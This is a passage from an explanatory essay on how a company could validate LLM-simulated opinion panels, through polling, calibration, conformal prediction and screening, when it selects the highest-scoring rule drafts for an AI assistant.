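where x̂_n is the winner of a search over n drafts. A company that has measured G(10) still doesn't know G(1,000). With the normally distributed errors from the earlier example, the first is about 5 points and the second about 11.5.

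### Four sets of test questions

The company could compare its simulated panel with people on four kinds of question, and a good result on each would support a different claim.

| Questions put to people | What a small error would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Old polls | The panel reproduces published opinion | Whether it could do so without having seen the results |
| New survey questions | The panel predicts opinion on questions that researchers thought of | Whether the company's drafts are like those questions |
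| Random drafts from the company's program | The panel is accurate on a typical draft | Whether it is accurate on the highest-scoring drafts |
| Winning drafts | The panel is accurate on what the search selects | Whether it would stay accurate with a larger search or a different model |

Testing a simulated panel on random drafts does not show how accurate it will be on the winner of a search. In the ethics-board example, the panel had a mean absolute error of 4.3 points on random drafts but overstated approval of the winner of a search over 1,000 drafts by an average of 46 points.

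Random drafts are still worth polling because the results can also show that the panel underrates some drafts people would like. Those drafts rarely win, so a company that polls only winners will not find out about them.

### Checks that need no poll

A company can rule out some panels before it pays for any human answers. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose three checks:

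- A model's estimate of the average opinion should fall between its estimates for men and for women.
- Its answers should stay about the same after a minor update.
- Groups should differ on subjects where a knowledgeable person would expect them to, and agree elsewhere.

They tried these checks on a task in which simulated men and women rated how harmful various claims would be to particular groups. The men and women simulated by GPT-3.5 gave significantly different ratings even to harmless claims such as "A circle is round". Those simulated by GPT-4 and Llama 3 gave almost the same ratings to claims about abortion, where the researchers expected a difference. No model passed every check. Newer models might do better, but passing would show only that a panel has no obvious defects.

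Model updates can also limit how long a validation lasts. Between the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, the average rating of claims about Black Americans rose by 2.05 points among simulated men and 0.50 points among simulated women. A company that validated its panel on one version would have to keep using that version or test the panel again.

### What polling would cost

For a single rule, the simplest validation is to poll people on the winning draft. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is small enough to tell 61% approval from 73%. The company could then announce the poll result instead of the simulated figure.

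Finding the panel's large errors by polling random drafts costs much more. If 1% of drafts contain the ethics-board promise, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A hundred people per draft would be enough to reveal a 40-point error, so the company would need 30,000 human answers. It could instead poll only the five drafts with the highest simulated approval, which would take 500 answers. Nearly all of those drafts would contain the promise, with simulated approval of 80% or more and real approval in the low 40s, so the poll would expose the problem. The top results are the best place to look for errors because the search has found the drafts that the panel overrates most.

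Polling several finalists and choosing the one with the highest result creates another, smaller selection problem. Suppose that 20 finalists all have real approval of 60%, and that the company polls a separate sample of 1,000 people on each. The sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.55 points, and the highest of 20 results will on average be 1.87 standard deviations too high, so the company would overstate the winner's approval by about 2.9 points. A new poll of the winner alone removes this inflation, because the company didn't use the new answers to choose the winner.

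### Correcting the panel with human answers

Relying on simulated approval makes more sense when a company has too many decisions to poll people on each one, as with the millions of judgements Leike had in mind. The company could poll people on some of the winning proposals and use the results to correct the simulated approval figures for all of them, an adjustment statisticians call calibration.

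A widely used version comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They combine many cheap predictions with a small number of real measurements. If the company has simulated approval for N winning drafts, and real approval as well for another m, its estimate of the average real approval is

(1/N) · Σ s(x_j) − (1/m) · Σ [ s(x_i) − a(x_i) ]

The first term is the average simulated approval over the N unpolled drafts. The second, called the rectifier, is the panel's average error on the m polled drafts.

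Suppose the company runs the same search of 1,000 drafts for each of 5,000 small rules, then polls people on a random 50 of the winning drafts. The 5,000 winners average 73% simulated approval, and the panel overstates approval of the 50 polled winners by an average of 11.5 points. Subtracting that error gives an estimate of 61.5% average approval for all the winners. With the earlier errors and 1,000 people per poll, the estimate has a margin of about 1 point. The panel doesn't need to be accurate for this method to work, because the polls measure its average error directly.

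But the correction applies to the average, and individual rules can still be badly wrong. If a fault like the ethics-board promise affects 1% of the winners, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 61% of the time.

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the measured and unmeasured cases come from the same distribution, and that the predictor was not trained on either. The company would break the first assumption if it polled 50 random drafts before the search and used their average error to correct the winner's simulated approval. Those polls would estimate E[e], the average error across all drafts, but the company needs E[e | the draft won], the average error among winning drafts. In the example with normally distributed errors, the panel's error on random drafts averages zero, so the correction would leave the winner at 73%. In the ethics-board example, the panel overstates approval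 of random drafts by only 0.4 points on average, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. The correction would lower the winner from 91% to 90.6%, while its real approval is 45%.

Older human answers can still help if the company uses them to learn how error changes with the score. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that fit the relationship between human and simulated answers. In the normal example, a line fitted to many random drafts would match the earlier formula for regression to the mean. It would correct the winner's 73% but fail on the ethics-board draft. Even in the normal example, few random drafts score near 73%, so the company would be relying on the line where there is little data.

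The company can collect better data by polling more of the high-scoring drafts. It can still get an unbiased average if it records each draft's chance of being in the poll and gives more weight to those with a low chance. Hullman and colleagues describe one such method, design-based supervised learning.

### Calibrating a poll of one draft

Calibration can also combine human and simulated answers about a single draft. The company would poll people on the winning draft, simulate those same people and many others, and use the comparison between human and simulated answers to make the poll more precise. This avoids the selection problem because the human answers are about the winning draft itself.

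The gain in precision is small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas combined with 100,000 simulated ones gave no more precision than 11,275 human decisions would alone. Another study, of two social surveys, found gains of up to 14%.

The company could expect only a small gain in precision from adding simulated answers to a real poll. Suppose the panel predicts 73% approval, the real figure is 61%, and the panel predicts 70% of individual answers correctly. The original formula for combining simulated and real answers would widen the margin of error of a 1,000-person poll from 3.0 points to 3.3, because the individual errors add more noise than the simulated answers remove. A later version gives the simulated answers less weight when they are poor predictors. With the best weight, the margin would shrink to 2.8 points, equivalent to polling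 about 135 more people.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the model's bias would do just as well using the human data alone. The company probably would if it were testing a single rule. Calibration is more useful when human answers are expensive or when small differences matter. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* extends calibration to randomized experiments, which could help a company compare two drafts. Researchers obtain predictions for every participant but human outcomes for only some, and the estimated average effect remains unbiased.

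### When a model chooses its own test cases

Protein engineers have a problem much like the company's. They train a model on proteins they have measured, use it to find new ones with high predicted quality, and then need to know how far to trust those predictions. The model's errors influence which proteins they choose, so its error on the measured proteins is a poor guide to its error on the new ones.

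Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. Their method gives each new design a range that contains its true quality with a chosen probability, such as 90%:

1. Take a possible value for the design's true quality, and calculate how large the model's error would be if that value were correct.
2. Compare that error with the model's errors on the measured proteins. Give more weight to proteins that the search is especially likely to produce.
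3. Keep the value if the error is no larger than the weighted 90th percentile.
4. Repeat for every possible value. The values that remain form the range.

The weights come from the ratio

v(x) = p_search(x) / p_measured(x)

where p_search(x) is the probability that the search produces x, and p_measured(x) is the probability of x in the process that generated the measured proteins. The model learned from the measured proteins, so changing one of them would change what the search produces. The full method recalculates the weights to allow for this. The 90% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, and doesn't apply to each design separately.

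Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein whose brightness other researchers had already measured. For one color, the ranges contained the true brightness about 90% to 92% of the time, but they grew wider as the search favored high predictions more strongly. With the strongest search and at most 192 measured proteins, many ranges were useless because they covered every brightness in the dataset. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a neural network on about 7.5 million variants of a viral shell protein. Even with that much data, more than 17% of the designs from the strongest search had infinitely wide ranges.

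The company's case is simpler if it fixes its panel before polling, because the poll results then can't affect the search. If it picks the best of n drafts, the ratio is

v(x) = n · F(x)^(n−1)

where F(x) is the share of drafts that score lower than x. The winner can therefore have a weight of up to n, while m random drafts have a total weight of about m. A 90% range has finite width only if the winner has less than a tenth of all the weight. To be safe, the company would need to poll about 9n random drafts, which is 90 for a search of 10 and 9,000 for a search of 1,000. Polling the winner would be far cheaper.

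The method also works only if the original process could have produced every design the search might choose. An optimizer that repeatedly edits its best drafts may reach text that the program would almost never have written on its own. The random drafts then contain no information about that text, however the company weights them.

### Making the search safer

A company could also try to reduce the selection gap by comparing fewer drafts, but this can sacrifice some real improvement. With normally distributed errors, cutting the search from 1,000 drafts to 10 lowers the winner's real approval from 61% to 55%. In the ethics-board example, the same cut raises it from 45% to 54%. To find out which situation it is in, the company would have to poll winners from searches of different sizes, repeating each search a few times because the winner's approval varies from one search to the next.

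Fannjiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off. For another color of fluorescence, average predicted brightness kept rising as the search got stronger, so someone looking only at the predictions would have kept strengthening it. But beyond a fairly weak setting, a design's range became less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of a known parent protein.

Another option is to penalize drafts that differ too much from ones people have already rated. The optimizer would then maximize

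s(x) − c · d(x)

where d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest polled draft and c sets the size of the penalty. This keeps the search near drafts for which the company has human data. But the usual measures of distance compare texts, and similar texts can get very different reactions. Adding one sentence about an ethics board barely changes a long rule, while rewriting the whole rule in simpler words changes the text a great deal without necessarily changing anyone's opinion of it. A better measure would count new promises, conditions and exceptions.

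The company could also require a draft to score well with panels built on several models. This would catch errors that only one model makes, but Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same errors. Disagreement between panels is therefore a good reason to poll a draft, but agreement is weaker evidence that the draft is safe. Fannjiang and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates from groups of models have no formal guarantee.

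Training the panel on human answers about past winners deals with errors more directly. If a poll shows that people dislike the ethics-board promise, the company can add the result to the panel's training data. Suh and colleagues recommend similar retraining for simulated users. The panel may then stop overrating the promise, but the next search will favor whatever else it overrates. If the drafts contain five such phrases, the company might need five rounds to find them all. Predicting the answers about past winners well would not validate the retrained panel, because it was trained on them. The company would need to poll people on a new winner after each retraining.

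### Using the panel only to screen drafts

The best argument for simulated panels is that a company can use them to choose which drafts to show to people, even if the simulated approval figures are wrong. The table compares several ways of choosing a draft in the example with normally distributed errors. Wherever the company uses polls, it asks 1,000 people about each draft.

| How the company chooses | Human answers | Average real approval of the chosen draft |
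|---|---|---|
| Highest simulated approval among 1,000 drafts | 0 | 61% |
| Best poll result among 20 random drafts | 20,000 | 59% |
| Best poll result among the panel's top 5 | 5,000 | 64% |
| Best poll result among the panel's top 20 | 20,000 | 65% |
| Best poll result among all 1,000 drafts | 1,000,000 | 65% |

Polling only the 20 drafts the simulated panel rates highest works almost as well as polling every draft, at a fiftieth of the cost. The panel provides this large benefit even though it overestimates approval of its top-rated draft by 11.5 points.

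A study of auctions also supports screening. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had five language models bid under different auction rules and compared the bids with people's in published experiments. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so the best strategy is to bid somewhat less than the item is worth to them. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid the item's full value. The researchers measured how far bids were from the theoretical best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid.

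| Bidder | Error in first-price auctions | Error in second-price auctions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

First-price auctions were harder for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, as they are for people. Across five auction formats, the order of difficulty was the same for GPT-4o as for people in eight of the ten possible pairs. But the models' errors often differed from people's in size and direction. In second-price auctions, about 92% of the human bids that differed from the item's value were too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's were too low.

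Shah and colleagues recommend having several models rank the candidate designs, then testing the best ones in a human experiment. They also advise checking that each model reproduces known human rankings before using it on new designs. This check is necessary because upgrading to a model that reasons better could make the simulation less accurate. GPT-5-mini, for example, bid almost perfectly, so its errors contained hardly any information about which auctions people find difficult.

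The savings are considerable. The GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, and the researchers put a comparable human study at roughly $15,000.

However, these results only indirectly support screening drafts of a rule. The models' task was to maximize profit, not to answer as particular people, and the researchers had to reconstruct the human errors from published summaries. People's errors were also more than four times as large in one of these formats as in the other, so the formats are much easier to rank than similar drafts. When Shah and colleagues changed only the description of a second-price auction to one that helps people bid well, GPT-4o and Claude bid better but Gemini bid worse. They think Gemini had little room to improve because its bids were already nearly right.

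Hullman and colleagues raise a similar concern about using simulations to choose among study designs. They warn that a simulated ranking is less informative than its precise order implies, and that small biases can produce many false positives when the real effects are small. In one project they cite, simulations got the direction of 10 of 12 effects right, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects.

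### Screening is also selection

Screening is still subject to the optimizer's curse, because the panel selects drafts partly because of its own errors. The human poll keeps those errors out of the announced figure, but it can't recover good drafts that the panel rejected. In the normal example, the most popular of the 1,000 drafts has about a one in three chance of being in the panel's top five, and a little over a 60% chance of being in its top 20.

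Large errors can also fill the shortlist with bad drafts. In the ethics-board example, nearly all of the top five contain the promise, so even the best of them would probably be less popular than a random draft. With a shortlist of 20, about half would not contain it, and polling all 20 would usually identify a draft with real approval of about 64%. A longer shortlist protects the company against faults it doesn't know about. Excluding near-duplicates also helps, because a search that edits its highest-scoring drafts could otherwise fill all 20 places with drafts that share the same mistake.

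The company should also put a few random or low-scoring drafts in the poll. If people like them as much as the finalists, the panel isn't helping. The company might also notice if the panel consistently underrates some kind of proposal, such as rules written in blunt language.

The company should report the full search even if it used the panel only for screening. "We polled 20 drafts" leaves out the 980 that people never saw, and readers might wrongly conclude that the public had considered all the main options.

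### What a poll of the winner cannot show

A poll can establish that 61% of people approve of a rule after reading it once, but not that they understood it or would still approve after hearing objections. Someone might like the idea of an assistant that gives its political opinion only when a user asks twice, without having considered that the assistant could influence millions of voters with the same opinion.

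The company could test this by showing a random half of its respondents the best arguments on both sides before asking for their view. With 500 people in each half, the difference in approval would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Much lower approval among those who read the arguments would suggest that the support was shallow. A few factual questions about what the rule allows would also show whether people approved of the actual rule or one they had imagined.

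The company can find out whether approval lasts only after the assistant starts following the rule. It could ask the same people again a few months later, when some of them will have heard the assistant express an opinion they strongly disagree with, rather than just having read a draft.

These checks become more important if the company starts using polls to choose its drafts. The search then maximizes approval after one quick reading, so a draft can win by sounding better than it is. Even though real people would have given every answer, they might stop supporting the winning draft once they had lived with it.
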